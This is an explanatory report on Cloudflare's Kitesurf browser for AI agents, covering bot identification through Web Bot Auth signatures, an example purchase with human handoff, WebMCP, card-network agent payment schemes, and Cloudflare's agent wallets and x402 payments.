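Cloudflare publishes no general list of compatible sites and advises developers to test the sites they need. The quickest way is to use the public playground, but Nugraha found that it stops a page after 20 seconds of processor time or 60 seconds in total, so a page that fails there might just have needed longer.

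Trying Kitesurf first and repeating failed jobs in Chromium would keep much of the saving in processor time. If one screenshot in ten had to run again, the average processor time in the launch test would be about 497 milliseconds, less than half what Chromium alone would use. This approach would save processor time as long as fewer than about two thirds of the jobs failed, but it would not reduce waiting time.

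### What the open-source release allows

Cloudflare published Kitesurf under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including in commercial products, provided they keep the required notices. Chromium was already open source, so the release removed one of Chromium's advantages over Kitesurf.

Running Kitesurf on a developer's own computer takes four commands once the build tools are installed, according to Zorz. The first build is slow because it compiles the Rust code, but later builds reuse most of the compiled code. Wrangler, Cloudflare's command-line tool for Workers, then runs the engine locally, and a Puppeteer script can connect to it. Linuxiac notes that this doesn't require deploying anything to Cloudflare.

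Developers who test a Worker with Wrangler normally run it on their own machine, but calls from there to the hosted Kitesurf fail with an error unless they set the connection to "remote", which sends the request to Cloudflare. With the source code, they can test against a local copy of Kitesurf instead and change the engine if they find a fault.

To put a copy online, a developer has to add the missing login and pay for a Workers Paid plan, because the free plan doesn't include Dynamic Workers. The copy still runs on Cloudflare's machines, although Zorz calls this self-hosting. A company can run Chromium on its own servers or with almost any cloud provider.

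### Other light browsers for agents

Kitesurf is one of several attempts to give agents a lighter browser than Chromium. Lightpanda is another headless browser built for automated use, and obscura, which inspired Kitesurf, had more than 22,000 stars on GitHub in August. Nobody appears to have compared either with Kitesurf on the same pages using the same measurements.

Makers' own figures can be misleading when they measure different things. Wraith Browser's *Performance Benchmarks*, for example, advertises 8 to 12 MB per session and about 50 milliseconds per page, which looks far better than Kitesurf's 39.4 MiB and 820 milliseconds for HTML. Wraith's developers time only the engine's work, from requesting a page to producing a snapshot, while Cloudflare timed whole Quick Actions. To get memory per session, Wraith's developers divide the total used by one server program by the number of sessions.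 They also advertise more than 1,000 sessions on a server with 4 GB of memory, but at 8 MB each, those sessions would need at least 8 GB, so the two claims can't describe the same conditions.

eesel AI recommends that developers who have trouble with Kitesurf try Browser Run's Chromium before looking at other products, because switching requires changing only one parameter in the request.

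## Does Cloudflare's bot blocking let Kitesurf through?

Cloudflare documents no exemption that would let Kitesurf past the bot protection it sells to websites. Cloudflare's *FAQ* for Browser Run states that the company always identifies the service's requests as bot traffic and that each site's owner chooses whether to block them. Kitesurf is probably easier to block than Browser Run's Chromium, because it fails challenges that check for an ordinary browser's encryption fingerprint.

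At launch, some developers suspected that Cloudflare would give Kitesurf special treatment. InfoQ reports that a Hacker News user asked whether Cloudflare's network would let these browsers bypass its own checks or block them like any other provider's scraper (a program that copies content from websites). A Reddit user complained that Cloudflare was helping AI scrape websites while selling a service to prevent it, and called this the most blatant "playing both sides" they had seen in a while. When Cloudflare published the code in November, people who build agents asked on Reddit whether a browser from a company that blocks bots would get past bot detection, according to InfoQ. Unlike site owners, these developers presumably hoped it would.

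Cloudflare's developers told the first critics that Kitesurf doesn't try to hide and that sites could already block it. A site has to recognise the browser to block it, and Cloudflare's main method for recognising bots is Web Bot Auth, which lets a bot sign its requests.

### How a bot signs a request

Sites have mostly recognised bots by their user-agent string or IP address. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why neither works well. Any program can send any user-agent string, and even an honest agent may give the name of a common browser so that pages display properly. Kitesurf's playground does this by identifying itself as Chrome. An IP address often belongs to a cloud company that rents its machines to many customers, so it doesn't show which customer's bot sent the request.

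With Web Bot Auth, the bot's operator creates two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it publishes. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. A signed visit to an online shop works like this:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a file at a fixed path on its own web domain.
2. Before the bot requests a page, its software signs a short text. This includes the shop's domain or the page's full address, the operator's web address, the times when the signature starts and expires, and an identifier for the key.
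3. The bot sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the operator's address.
4. The shop's server reads the operator's address, fetches the public key from there and checks the signature. A company that handles the shop's traffic, such as Cloudflare, can do this instead. Either one can keep a copy of the key for later visits.
5. The shop applies its own rules to that operator. It may let the bot in, limit how many pages it can open, or block it.

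The check fails if anyone changes a signed part of the request. A signature made for one shop doesn't work at another, because it covers the shop's domain. But if the bot signs only the domain, anyone who obtains the signature can attach it to other requests to that shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours. A bot can also sign the page's path, so that the signature works only for that path.

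A bot isn't required to sign the body of a request, which would contain the details of an order form. To protect those details, it has to add and sign a digest, a short code calculated from the body. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most bots only read pages. A shop that takes orders from agents would have good reason to ask for it.

The operator's identity is its web address, so the operator can change keys without losing its reputation. It publishes the new key next to the old one for a while, then removes the old one. A stolen private key is harder to deal with. The operator can only take down the public key, and any site with a saved copy will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it refreshes that copy. In Meunier and Major's example, a site may keep its copy for a day.

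Sites also have to check the key and the address together. Suppose a stranger publishes a key on their own domain and visits a shop, which saves the key. The stranger then signs a second request with the same key but gives Cloudflare's address as the operator's. If the shop only checks whether it knows the key, it would mistake the stranger for Cloudflare. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key with the address it came from.

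### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's private key signed those parts of the request. For Browser Run, that means the request came from Cloudflare's browser service. The signature doesn't identify the customer, and Meunier and Major write that it doesn't show whether an agent is harmless or has permission for what it is doing. One customer might be comparing hotel prices while another copies a hotel's whole price list for a competitor, and both would have valid signatures from Browser Run.

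A successful check also proves that nobody tampered on the way with the parts of the request that Browser Run signs, though Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers* claims this for the whole request. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for web developers, notes that the draft doesn't require bots to sign their user-agent string. The encrypted connection should protect the unsigned parts from outsiders, but a site shouldn't treat a signature as proof that the user-agent string is true.

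An operator with a bad reputation can also start again with a new address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the method for honest bots that want sites to recognise them. The method is therefore more useful for letting trusted bots in than for keeping bad ones out. A site can't block every visitor without a signature, because ordinary browsers don't sign their requests and this would block people too.

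### How far the standard has got

Web Bot Auth is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. On 1 September 2026, an IETF working group adopted the text by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google as its first official document. The group can change any part of it, and this version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

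Some of the group's members were sceptical at first. At a meeting in Montreal, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the earlier drafts and wanted the group to define the problem and use cases first (IETF minutes, 2025). Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a lighter-weight method. With mutual TLS, a bot shows a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, instead of signing each request. Cloudflare had discussed a version of this in its original proposal, alongside signed requests.

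The choice between a certificate and a signature matters because many sites have a company like Cloudflare between them and their visitors. A certificate identifies the bot only to the machine it connects to, which here belongs to that company. A signature is part of the request, so the company can pass it on and the site can check it too. Meunier and Major give this as a reason for their approach.

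The group is also considering whether bots need to name themselves at all. It scheduled 40 minutes of its July 2026 meeting for Meunier's draft and another 40 for Rescorla's proposal, "Anonymous Bot Authentication" (IETF, 2026). Judging by its title, the proposal would presumably let a bot prove something about itself without telling the site which bot it is.

Companies have started using Web Bot Auth before the standard is final. Cloudflare checks signatures on its network, and the browser maker Lightpanda reports that Akamai, a rival network, has added Web Bot Auth to its bot management. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity publish keys for their bots, according to specification.website. Sites that aren't Cloudflare customers can also check Browser Run's signature, because anyone can access Cloudflare's public keys.

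### How Browser Run identifies itself

Cloudflare adds several headers to every Browser Run request, and its customers can't remove or change them. Three of them carry the Web Bot Auth signature. The others are plain labels, including a flag for Cloudflare's browser infrastructure and a unique identifier for the request.

Any program could copy the plain labels, so a site that wants to allow Browser Run should check the signature. The labels are enough to block it, because customers can't remove them and another program that copied them would only be blocked too.

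Cloudflare gives a separate identity to Browser Run's crawl endpoint, a tool that collects many pages from a site in one job lasting up to seven days. All other sessions share a single identity:

| | Ordinary sessions | Crawl endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Used for | Quick Actions and browsers controlled through CDP | Collecting many pages from a site |
| User-agent string | Chrome's by default; customers can change it | CloudflareBrowserRenderingCrawler/1.0; customers can't change it |
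| Signing keys | One set for all customers | A separate set for all customers |
| Follows robots.txt | Cloudflare makes no such promise | Yes, by default |
| Bot protection | Cloudflare identifies it as a bot, and the site decides | Same, and Cloudflare states that it can't bypass CAPTCHAs or bot protection |

A robots.txt file lists the parts of a site that its owner wants bots to avoid. Cloudflare states in its public bot directory that the crawler honours these files, but does not say so in the entry for ordinary Browser Run sessions. Cloudflare's *robots.txt and sitemaps* suggests that owners can use the file to keep Browser Run out, but the crawler is the only Browser Run tool it shows how to block by name. Ordinary sessions use Chrome's user-agent string by default, so they have no distinctive name to put in a rule.

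One argument for treating crawlers and agents differently is that a crawler may download a whole site, while an agent that opens one page for its user behaves more like a person with a browser. But ordinary agent sessions can also open page after page, and a site owner who relies on robots.txt has no documented protection from them. Cloudflare warns that robots.txt is only advisory and recommends technical controls such as a firewall.

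Cloudflare's firewall can recognise each of the two identities by its bot detection ID, a number. Site owners need an Enterprise plan, Cloudflare's plan for large organisations, to let Browser Run in by this ID, because cheaper plans don't include the necessary firewall fields. Blocking by ID presumably requires the same plan. Owners on cheaper plans can still set their servers to reject requests with Browser Run's headers.

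Browser Run also doesn't let its customers choose a new IP address for each request. All its traffic comes from Cloudflare's address ranges, which gives sites another, less precise way to recognise it.

### Does Kitesurf sign its requests?

Kitesurf sessions in Browser Run probably carry the same signature as Chromium sessions, but Cloudflare doesn't state this explicitly in its documentation. It does state that it adds the headers to "every request made through Browser Run", which should include Kitesurf's. At launch, Cloudflare's developers also referred critics to the Browser Run pages about headers and bot detection.

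However, the page about headers doesn't mention Kitesurf, although Cloudflare updated it three weeks after the launch. It still says that CDP sessions use the user-agent string of "the underlying Chrome version" by default, which Kitesurf doesn't have. Neither Cloudflare's documentation for Kitesurf nor the launch post by Martinho and colleagues mentions signatures. A customer could check in a few minutes by using Kitesurf to open a page on their own server and reading the request headers.

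Copies of Kitesurf that developers run themselves shouldn't have Browser Run's signature unless Cloudflare adds it as requests leave its network, which Cloudflare doesn't describe doing. The published code can hardly include Browser Run's private key, because anyone who downloaded it could then sign as Browser Run. Cloudflare doesn't mention signatures in its announcement of the source code, and neither does Zorz in explaining how to run a copy. Web Bot Auth is open to everyone, so the owner of a copy could create a key and sign with that instead, but would probably have to write the signing code.

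Cloudflare promises to identify every request from Browser Run as bot traffic, but a site's rules for Browser Run may not catch requests from a copy. Cloudflare may be able to recognise copies on its own network in some other way, but it has much less control over one that runs on a developer's laptop. Developers can also change the headers their copies send. Site owners already face these problems, because anyone can run a modified copy of Chromium.

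### Is Cloudflare playing both sides?

The critics are right that Cloudflare can earn money from both site owners and bot operators, but it already could when Browser Run offered only Chromium. If Kitesurf makes browsers cheaper to run, site owners could have to deal with more automated visits.

Cloudflare's documented rules suggest that it doesn't let its own browser through. According to the documentation, Browser Run's customers can't remove the identifying headers, and Cloudflare always labels their requests as bot traffic. If Cloudflare did let its browser through, the conflict would be much worse, because it would be selling a way around protection that other customers had paid for. No independent group appears to have tested Cloudflare's claims. A fair test would send Kitesurf and a similar browser from another provider to the same protected sites and compare how often each got in.

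Cloudflare says site owners keep control, which is true, but they have to use it. Cloudflare states in its FAQ that it "does not enforce bot protection by default", so a site whose owner has never changed the settings may be open to Browser Run. Owners without an Enterprise plan also have less precise tools for treating Browser Run differently from other bots. A large retailer can write separate rules for ordinary sessions and the crawler in Cloudflare's dashboard, while a small shop may need a programmer to do the same on its own server.

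Critics also worry that Cloudflare gains power over who may browse the web. Its bot directory lists both of Browser Run's identities as verified, so a site that admits all verified bots could let Browser Run in even if the site's owner has never considered Cloudflare's browser. Other companies can apply for verified status, and Lightpanda reports that Cloudflare accepts applications from bots that use Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare has a clear conflict of interest, because it rules on competitors' applications while its own product is already verified, but that doesn't prove favouritism.

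Web Bot Auth limits Cloudflare's power because a bot's operator can publish a key without Cloudflare's permission, and a site can check one without Cloudflare's help. But specification.website predicts that most sites will benefit from it through the company that carries their traffic before they change any code. Because Cloudflare carries so much of the internet's traffic, its default settings, and those of a few rivals, could then determine how signed and unsigned bots are treated across much of the web.

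Cloudflare also argues in a post that protection has to change because the line between bots and people "is fading". A program visiting a shop may now be acting for a customer who wants to buy something, so a shop that blocks every program could lose sales. If agents identify themselves, a site can record how each one behaves and decide which to admit.

This works well when a company signs for a single agent, but less well for Browser Run, whose customers all share an identity. If one customer's agent overloads a shop with requests and the shop blocks that identity, it also blocks every other customer's agent. Meunier and Major recommend that an operator use separate keys for agents it wants sites to tell apart. They also allow several signatures on one request, so the company behind an agent could sign as well as the browser service. Cloudflare doesn't document either option for individual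 Browser Run customers. Its cloudflare.pay handles are meant to identify the account behind an agent, but only to merchants the agent shows its handle to.

Signing also makes agents easier to block. Developers have a reason to accept this if sites give signed agents better access than anonymous ones. But if sites mostly use the signature to turn agents away, developers who need to reach those sites will have a reason to choose a browser that doesn't sign.

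## Can an agent use Kitesurf to buy from an online shop?

An agent can probably use Kitesurf to find a product and add it to the basket at some shops, but it is likely to get stuck when it has to log in or pay. Nobody appears to have published an account of a purchase made with Kitesurf. Cloudflare's shopping demonstrations date from April, before Kitesurf existed, and ran in Browser Run's Chromium. In one, an automated browser added a bomber jacket to a basket. In another, an agent searched Amazon for an orange lava lamp and compared the options, then handed over to a person because Amazon required a login to complete the purchase.

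### Buying a kettle

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to buy an electric kettle for under $40 from an online shop that has no special features for agents.

The agent's software opens a Kitesurf session and loads the shop's homepage. The purchase may stop there, because Kitesurf fails some of the bot challenges that shops use. A shop that lets everyone see its homepage may still present a challenge at login or payment, where fraud would cost it more.

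If the page loads, the agent has to find the search box. It can look at a screenshot or read the DOM, but a shop's DOM may contain thousands of elements that only affect the layout. Browser Run can also return an accessibility tree, a shorter outline of the page originally meant for tools such as screen readers. Cloudflare says the tree lists each element's role, name and state, so the agent would see a search box and a button without the surrounding layout code.

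The agent types "electric kettle" and waits for the results. Copes recommends waiting for a particular element rather than for all network activity to stop, so the software might wait for the first price to appear. Shops often use JavaScript to build their result lists and price filters. If a script needs a web feature that Kitesurf lacks, the list may stay empty. A script that relies heavily on eval may work but run slowly.

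Comparing kettles suits Kitesurf best because it requires no login and the agent can fetch each product page with a separate Quick Action, as Markdown that takes up little of the model's limited input. The price limit is harder to check because a $36 kettle with $6 delivery costs $42, and many shops don't show the delivery charge until checkout.

Once the agent adds a kettle to the basket, the shop has to recognise the agent from one page to the next, usually with a cookie. Kitesurf keeps a separate cookie jar for each page. Martinho and colleagues don't say whether the jar survives when the same tab moves to a new address, but it presumably does, since most shopping baskets wouldn't work otherwise. A second tab would probably have its own jar and show an empty basket, so the agent should stay in the tab where it started. It should also check that the basket contains exactly one kettle, because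 clicking again on a slow page could add another.

Next, the agent may have to log in to the shop. It can skip this step if the shop offers guest checkout. Otherwise, it needs the user's password and perhaps a code sent to the user's phone.

Kitesurf's limit on long logged-in sessions may not prevent a quick purchase. An agent that takes 25 actions, with five seconds of model time for each, needs just over two minutes plus loading time, well below the ten-minute session that Martinho and colleagues advise against. Waiting for the user is riskier. Kitesurf doesn't accept the setting that keeps an idle Chromium session open, according to Cloudflare's *WebMCP*, so the session may close if the user takes a few minutes to find the code.

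Payment is the least certain step. The card form often sits in a frame run by a payment company, and the cardholder's bank may ask for approval in a pop-up or an app. Kitesurf supports frames, but the sites Cloudflare says it renders correctly don't include any shops or payment forms. A developer would have to place an order to test this step fully.

After paying, the agent should look for an order number or a confirmation page. If it finds neither, it could check the shop's order history, or ask the user whether a confirmation email has arrived, before trying again in Chromium.

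### Handing over to a person

When Kitesurf can't continue, the developer can switch to Browser Run's Chromium, where a person can also take control of the agent's browser through Live View.

Live View shows the page as it appears in the agent's browser, along with the DOM, error messages and network requests. A person can open it in Cloudflare's dashboard, on a separate Cloudflare web page or in Chrome's developer tools, according to Cloudflare's *Live View*. The viewer can click, type and submit forms in the remote browser. Cloudflare later added read-only links for people who should only watch.

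At first, the developer's software had to send the user a Live View link and keep checking whether the user had finished. Before Kitesurf's launch, Cloudflare added commands that let the software pause and resume properly. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes the procedure, which would work like this for the kettle:

1. The agent reaches the shop's login page, and its software asks Browser Run for a Live View link to that tab.
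2. The software sends the link to the user. It also sends Browser Run a handoff command with an instruction such as "log in to your account", then waits.
3. The user opens the link, logs in and selects "Done", or selects "Failed" if there is a problem.
4. Browser Run tells the software how the handover ended. It also does this if the user takes too long; Cloudflare sets a limit of ten minutes in its example.
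5. If the login worked, the agent continues in the same session with the kettle still in the basket.

The user types the password directly into the remote browser, so the model doesn't need to know it. However, Cloudflare's session recordings capture keyboard activity, so a developer who uses them should check what they contain. A person can also solve a CAPTCHA through Live View, but this won't help if the shop refuses all traffic from Browser Run.

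None of this works in Kitesurf, because its sessions have no Live View, according to Cloudflare. A person can operate a page by hand in Kitesurf's public playground, but that opens a separate session, which presumably wouldn't contain the agent's basket.

Switching browsers halfway through has the same problem. The new Chromium session wouldn't have the cookies from Kitesurf unless the developer found a way to copy them, so the agent would probably have to fill the basket again. It would be simpler to search and compare in Kitesurf, then open the chosen kettle's page in Chromium to add it to the basket and check out.

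Doing the whole purchase in Chromium would be even simpler, and the extra cost is tiny because a ten-minute session costs at most 1.5 cents at Browser Run's hourly rate. Kitesurf's savings matter more to a company that compares prices on thousands of pages than to someone buying one item.

### How WebMCP replaces some of the clicking

With WebMCP, the shop gives the agent a list of functions, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to use a shop designed for people. Each function has a name, a description and a set of inputs, and the shop specifies whether each input is text, a number or something else.

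A kettle shop could offer a function called search_products that takes the product as text and a maximum price as a number. The agent would call it with "electric kettle" and 40, and the page would return matching products and their prices as data. The agent wouldn't need to find the search box or move a price slider, and the function could stay the same if the shop redesigned the page.

The page registers its functions with the browser through JavaScript, and the agent gets the current list from the browser. The list can change as the agent moves through the site. When the agent calls a function, the page's code runs in the session already open, so it can use the same login and basket. Kitesurf also supports a simpler method, in which the site's developer adds a name and description to an existing web form.

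Cloudflare demonstrates WebMCP by booking a room on a sample hotel site. The agent calls search_location with "Paris", then uses filter_search_results, a new function available on the results page, to find hotels with breakfast. It chooses one and calls start_booking, then complete_booking with the guest's name and email address. The site completes the booking only after a person clicks "Confirm Reservation". The complete_booking function doesn't require card details, so the demonstration shows little about how an agent would pay.

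Browser Run has supported WebMCP since 15 April 2026, but in Chromium it works only in experimental "lab" sessions, which Cloudflare says customers shouldn't use for production work. Kitesurf got its own version on 28 September and doesn't need a lab session, but an agent can't complete the hotel booking there because Kitesurf lacks Live View, so nobody can click the confirmation button. Cloudflare suggests running functions that need confirmation by hand in the playground, which means a person does the agent's work. A developer who wants WebMCP with human confirmation therefore has to use a Chromium lab session.

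Agents that control Kitesurf through CDP can't see WebMCP functions in frames or pop-ups, where payment forms often appear. Kitesurf also ignores the WebMCP rules that let a site restrict which pages may offer functions.

### Where WebMCP works

Few shopping agents can rely on WebMCP yet. Chrome and Edge offer it on public websites through origin trials, temporary tests that a site's owner has to register for. Support in early December 2026 was as follows:

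| Browser | WebMCP support |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Origin trial from version 149 to 156, with general release planned for version 157 |
| Edge | Origin trial, starting with version 150 |
| Brave | Experimental, through its AI assistant Leo |
| Firefox | None listed; its developer, Mozilla, is neutral on the proposal |
| Safari | None listed; the developers of its engine, WebKit, oppose the proposal |
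| ChatGPT's desktop browser | Available to some users since 25 August |
| Kitesurf | Available since 28 September, with the limits above |

Chrome's release plan comes from Chromium's *Intent to Experiment*, which gives its version numbers as estimates. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), dated 2 December, still tells owners of live sites to register for the Edge trial. Most of the other entries come from Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, which checked support in August. It also reports that WebKit's developers object to WebMCP for reasons including privacy and security.

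WebMCP is a draft from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and is not on the W3C's track to become an official standard. It has also changed quickly, as Nabors (2026) points out in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*. WebMCP's developers removed some commands and moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser, so shops that adopted it early may have had to rewrite their code.

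Shops also have to offer the right functions. In August, the e-commerce company Shopify added ten to every shop built with Liquid, its standard system for designing shop pages. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT's browser can use them to look through a shop's products and fill a basket. But the proceed_to_checkout function opens the checkout page without completing the purchase. Nobody appears to have reported that these functions work in Kitesurf. If they do, they would help with the steps Kitesurf already handles best, but the agent would still have to manage the payment form by itself.

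Cloudflare offers another way for shops to add functions. *Give any website a WebMCP interface* (Rowe) describes a preview, also from August, that lets a site's owner turn on WebMCP in Cloudflare's dashboard without changing the site's code. The preview provides two sets of functions. One reads information about where images came from, and the other passes on functions from the site's existing server for AI tools. A kettle shop without such a server wouldn't get a product search this way.

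### Paying by card through Visa or Mastercard

WebMCP gives a shop no proof of who operates an agent or whether a cardholder has authorised it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay are meant to provide that proof. Both build on Web Bot Auth, the method bots use to sign their requests. *Securing agentic commerce* (Lohe and Allen, 2025) describes the two schemes, which Cloudflare was then working on with both companies.

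With either scheme, the kettle purchase would go like this:

1. The agent's developer registers the agent with the card company, which publishes the agent's public key in its own directory.
2. While the agent looks at kettles, it signs its requests and adds a tag, "agent-browser-auth", to show that it is only browsing.
3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, checks the signature and makes sure that the agent hasn't used the same nonce before. A nonce is a unique value in each signature, which stops someone from copying a valid request and sending it again.
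4. The shop tells the agent how it wants to be paid. It can ask for a network token, which stands in for the card number, or have the agent fill in the ordinary guest checkout form. Very small payments are a third option.
5. When the agent is ready to pay, it signs the request with a different tag, "agent-payer-auth", and includes the payment details.
6. The card company can link the transaction to the cardholder, which helps show who is accountable for it.

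According to Lohe and Allen, a shop can learn from either scheme that the card company has registered the agent, whether the agent is browsing or buying, and which customer it represents. The main difference they describe is that each company keeps its own directory. An agent that uses both kinds of card would presumably need to register twice.

A shop could use this information to let registered agents in while blocking other bots. Lohe and Allen said Cloudflare would create ready-made rules for this, so shops wouldn't have to change their own systems. The separate tags also let a shop treat browsing and buying differently. For example, it could let any registered agent compare kettles but check more carefully before accepting an order.

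The schemes give a shop less information about what the user wanted. Lohe and Allen begin by asking how a shop can know what instructions the customer gave the agent, but they describe no feature that directly solves this problem. As they present it, a shop would know that a registered agent wanted to buy a $42 kettle for a particular cardholder, but not that the cardholder had set a limit of $40. The agent or its payment method would have to enforce that limit.

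Neither scheme appears to be built into Kitesurf. Browser Run's shared signature doesn't identify the agent that Visa or Mastercard registered, so the agent would need to add its own signature. Cloudflare doesn't document a way to do this in Kitesurf. Lohe and Allen's sample code avoids the problem by having a Worker sign and send a request without a browser.

Chromium sessions in Browser Run may offer a way around this. Cloudflare has added an option that sends a session's requests for chosen websites through another Worker, which can add authentication. A developer might use that Worker to attach a Visa or Mastercard signature, although Cloudflare doesn't give this as an example.

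It is unclear how widely shops use either scheme in late 2026. Lohe and Allen don't say how many agents had registered or how many shops were taking part, and much of what they describe was still planned, including support in Cloudflare's software for building agents. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents a Browser of Their Own* (2026) reports from the company's own research that only 23% of merchants could clearly identify both visits from AI and the purchases that followed. A shop that uses one of the schemes should be able to identify both, at least for registered agents, so the low figure suggests that neither scheme was yet routine.

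## How do Cloudflare's wallets let an agent pay?

Cloudflare designed its wallets to let an agent attach a payment of a few cents to a web request, within limits the owner sets. The payments are in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The seller has to accept such payments, and an ordinary kettle shop probably doesn't. The wallets can't hold money yet, so most of the design is still a plan.

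### Why agents give up on a new API

Papper says agents so often leave the login page, card form and API key to their users because the agents have no lasting identity to sign up with and no payment method of their own.

This matters most when an agent is comparing services. To test ten translation APIs, its user might have to open ten accounts and enter a card ten times before knowing whether any is good. Most people would try one or two and settle for whichever worked. Papper expects agents to try dozens or even hundreds of services if each trial costs a few cents and needs no account.

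Some of the obstacles are deliberate. Sellers require accounts to know who uses their APIs and to stop one person from claiming the same free trial repeatedly. If buyers pay with every request, sellers don't have to trust them to pay later, but this doesn't prevent repeated free trials. Cloudflare therefore plans to give agents names as well as wallets.

### Account Wallets and Virtual Wallets

An Account Wallet belongs to the person or organisation with the Cloudflare account. The owner will be able to add money, withdraw it and decide how much each agent can spend. Roberts reports that the money will arrive by bank transfer and be converted into stablecoins. Eligible users will also be able to deposit stablecoins they already own. Account Wallets can receive payments too, so a company could sell data to other people's agents and let its own agents spend the proceeds.

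Each agent gets a Virtual Wallet, which its software operates with an API key. The owner can set an allowance that caps the agent's total spending, restrict payments to approved sellers, and limit the size of any single payment. Papper suggests, for example, that a company could give every employee a Virtual Wallet with $100 a week for using AI models. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloudflare launches wallets for AI agents & payments*, compares this to how companies manage employee cards and prepaid budgets.

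Someone who reaches a limit can ask for more. A person with authority over the Account Wallet then decides whether to raise the limit or add a one-time amount. Papper also wants a person to review anything unusual, such as very fast spending, but doesn't explain how the system would detect it or whether payments would stop during the review.

The Defiant points out that Cloudflare's announcement doesn't specify the fees, which stablecoins and blockchains the wallets will use, or which partners will exchange ordinary money for stablecoins. It also doesn't say whether Cloudflare or another company will hold the money. An owner would want to know that before making a deposit, because whoever holds the money can probably freeze it.

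### Spending a $10 allowance

Suppose an owner gives a research agent a Virtual Wallet with a $10 allowance and a maximum payment of 50 cents. The agent needs company data from an API that costs 3 cents a call.

The allowance covers 333 calls, which cost $9.99. The agent could instead spend $3.00 on five test calls to each of 20 similar APIs at the same price, then use the remaining $7.00 for 233 calls to the best one.

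Now the agent finds a useful dataset for $2. The wallet still holds enough money, but it blocks the payment because $2 exceeds the 50-cent maximum, so the agent has to ask a person. Because of the maximum, the agent would also need at least 20 payments to empty the wallet. But the maximum offers little protection against a fault that makes the agent repeat a cheap call. At two calls a second, the $10 would be gone in less than three minutes.

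The list of approved sellers doesn't suit agents that explore hundreds of services, since the owner has to know a seller before approving it. Roberts describes the limits as optional, so an owner who wants the agent to explore could leave out the list and rely on a small allowance. The list makes more sense once the agent has settled on a few APIs.

InfoQ argues that these limits amount to a budget rather than a policy, because each one checks a single payment against a fixed number or list. An owner can't use them to stop an agent from buying the same data from two sellers within an hour. An owner also can't require approval before the first purchase from a new seller, although a list of approved sellers comes close if the agent can ask for a seller to be added. A developer who wants more complicated rules will have to build them into the agent's software.

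An agent could also overspend by making several payments at once. Suppose the research agent has 30 cents left and sends 20 calls at the same time, each costing 3 cents. If the wallet checks each call against the 30 cents before subtracting any of the others, it will approve all 20, for a total of 60 cents. Cloudflare could prevent this by setting aside 3 cents as soon as it approves each call. InfoQ notes that the company hasn't published how the allowance works in this case.

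### An x402 payment, message by message

A web server answers every request with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. The code 402 means "Payment Required", but it went almost unused for decades. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, created x402 to make use of the code.

The protocol is now in its second version, which changed the names of the headers that carry payment information. According to x402's *Migration Guide*, the header with the buyer's payment was X-PAYMENT in version 1 and is PAYMENT-SIGNATURE in version 2, so a guide that uses the older name is out of date. In version 2, the research agent would buy one call like this:

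1. The agent's software asks the API for the data, as it would for a free service.
2. The seller's server replies with status 402 and a PAYMENT-REQUIRED header. This contains the price, the token the seller accepts, the blockchain to use and the seller's address on it. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep.
3. The software chooses one of the seller's payment options, and the wallet signs an authorisation to transfer 3 cents to that address. The software then repeats its request with the authorisation in the PAYMENT-SIGNATURE header.
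4. The seller's server checks the authorisation. It can do this itself or use a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain for sellers.
5. The server prepares the data, and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain.
6. The server sends the data with status 200 and a receipt for the payment.

A seller can offer several ways to pay. According to documentation from Fireblocks, which runs a facilitator, each one has a separate entry, and the buyer picks the entry it prefers. Coinbase's facilitator has one command to verify a payment and another to settle it. An agent that already knows the terms can skip the first two steps, so it can make 333 calls to the same API without getting a price quote each time.

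The signed authorisation works rather like a cheque made out to one seller for a fixed amount. In this exchange, the money moves only after the seller has checked the signature, although Lohe describes the agent as paying before it repeats the request. According to *Payment networks and settlement* from Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS's competing tool for sellers checks the authorisation, fetches the content and takes the payment only if the fetch succeeded, so the agent doesn't pay for an error message if the seller's server fails. If the transfer then fails, the seller can withhold the content and lose only the cost of preparing it.

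A Virtual Wallet has to apply its limits before it signs a payment, because the seller can collect the money once it has the signature. The agent's software has only an API key, so Cloudflare's systems would presumably check the limits and sign the payment. In that case, the agent would never have the private key that controls the money.

x402 has broad support, but it isn't the only protocol of its kind. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, launched the x402 Foundation in July 2026 with 40 members, including Cloudflare, Visa, Mastercard, Google and AWS. Another member, the payments company Stripe, also helped create the rival Machine Payments Protocol with Tempo, a blockchain for payments. Cloudflare explains in its developer documentation that the rival protocol also uses status 402 but accepts cards as well as stablecoins, and that software built for it can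 pay x402 sellers. API Evangelist points out that Stripe's Steve Kaliski sits on x402's steering committee and is also a co-author of the rival's draft standard. Even the companies closest to the technology, in other words, haven't settled on one protocol.

### How a seller charges

The Monetization Gateway is meant to save sellers from writing their own software for all this. The seller writes a rule, such as "charge 1 cent for every request to an address that starts with /api/premium/". Cloudflare's network then quotes the price, checks the payment and passes only paid requests to the seller's server, so the seller doesn't need a billing system.

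Lohe also describes a rule for companies whose customers already have accounts. When someone without an account calls the company's API, the server normally returns status 401, "Unauthorized". The gateway would replace that response with a 402 that includes a price. The caller could then buy a single call without signing up, and existing customers would notice no change.

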